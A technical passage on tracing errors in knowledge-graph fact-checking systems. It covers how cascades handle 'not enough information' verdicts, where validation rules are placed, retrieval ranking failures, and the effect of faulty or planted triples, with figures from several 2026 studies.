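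The first gap in the evidence may not have caused the wrong verdict, because other evidence could have settled the claim. A developer can test this by replacing the suspected step's output with a correct one and rerunning the later steps. If the verdict becomes correct in several runs, the suspected step was probably responsible.

In a cascade, a lost triple does limited harm if the judge returns NEI, because the system then searches the web. If the judge instead treats related triples as decisive, that search never runs. The 9B model often treated related passages from full Wikipedia as decisive, although it might behave differently with triples.

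The position of a validation rule matters for the same reason. If a rule wrongly changes a verdict to NEI at the end of a pipeline, the final verdict is wrong, but after the graph stage of a cascade the same mistake only triggers an extra web search. Strict rules may therefore be more useful at the graph stage, provided the web stage can decide the claim.

An agent can find the right fact and still not use it. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) tested agents on 7,108 searches for entries in a graph. GPT-6-Luna's first answer was right 71.5% of the time. In 55% of its errors, it had found a correct entry but ranked it too low, and in 36% it had not found one. If only the top result is logged, both kinds of error look like failed searches.

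Faulty triples from the web can also lead an agent to run misguided searches. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), 2.4% of the 6,014 triples that a model extracted for a research agent were faulty, but only seven of the faulty ones led to new searches before the system corrected them. That agent could correct errors because it kept reading and revising its graph, which a checker cannot do if it passes its triples straight to the judge.

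False facts already in the graph are the hardest to trace. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) describes a test that planted errors in a graph before a system selected facts for a model. On one question-answering benchmark, facts with the subject and object reversed never reached the model. False values added alongside the correct ones always did, and a check against outside evidence caught 96.4% of them. Facts whose correct value had been replaced with a false one reached the model 98.4% of the time, and the check caught only 1.3% of those.

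Roku's outdated address in Wikidata would have the same effect as a substituted value. Every step would appear to have worked, and the verdict would pass even the stance rule, so the log must also record the date and source of each triple.
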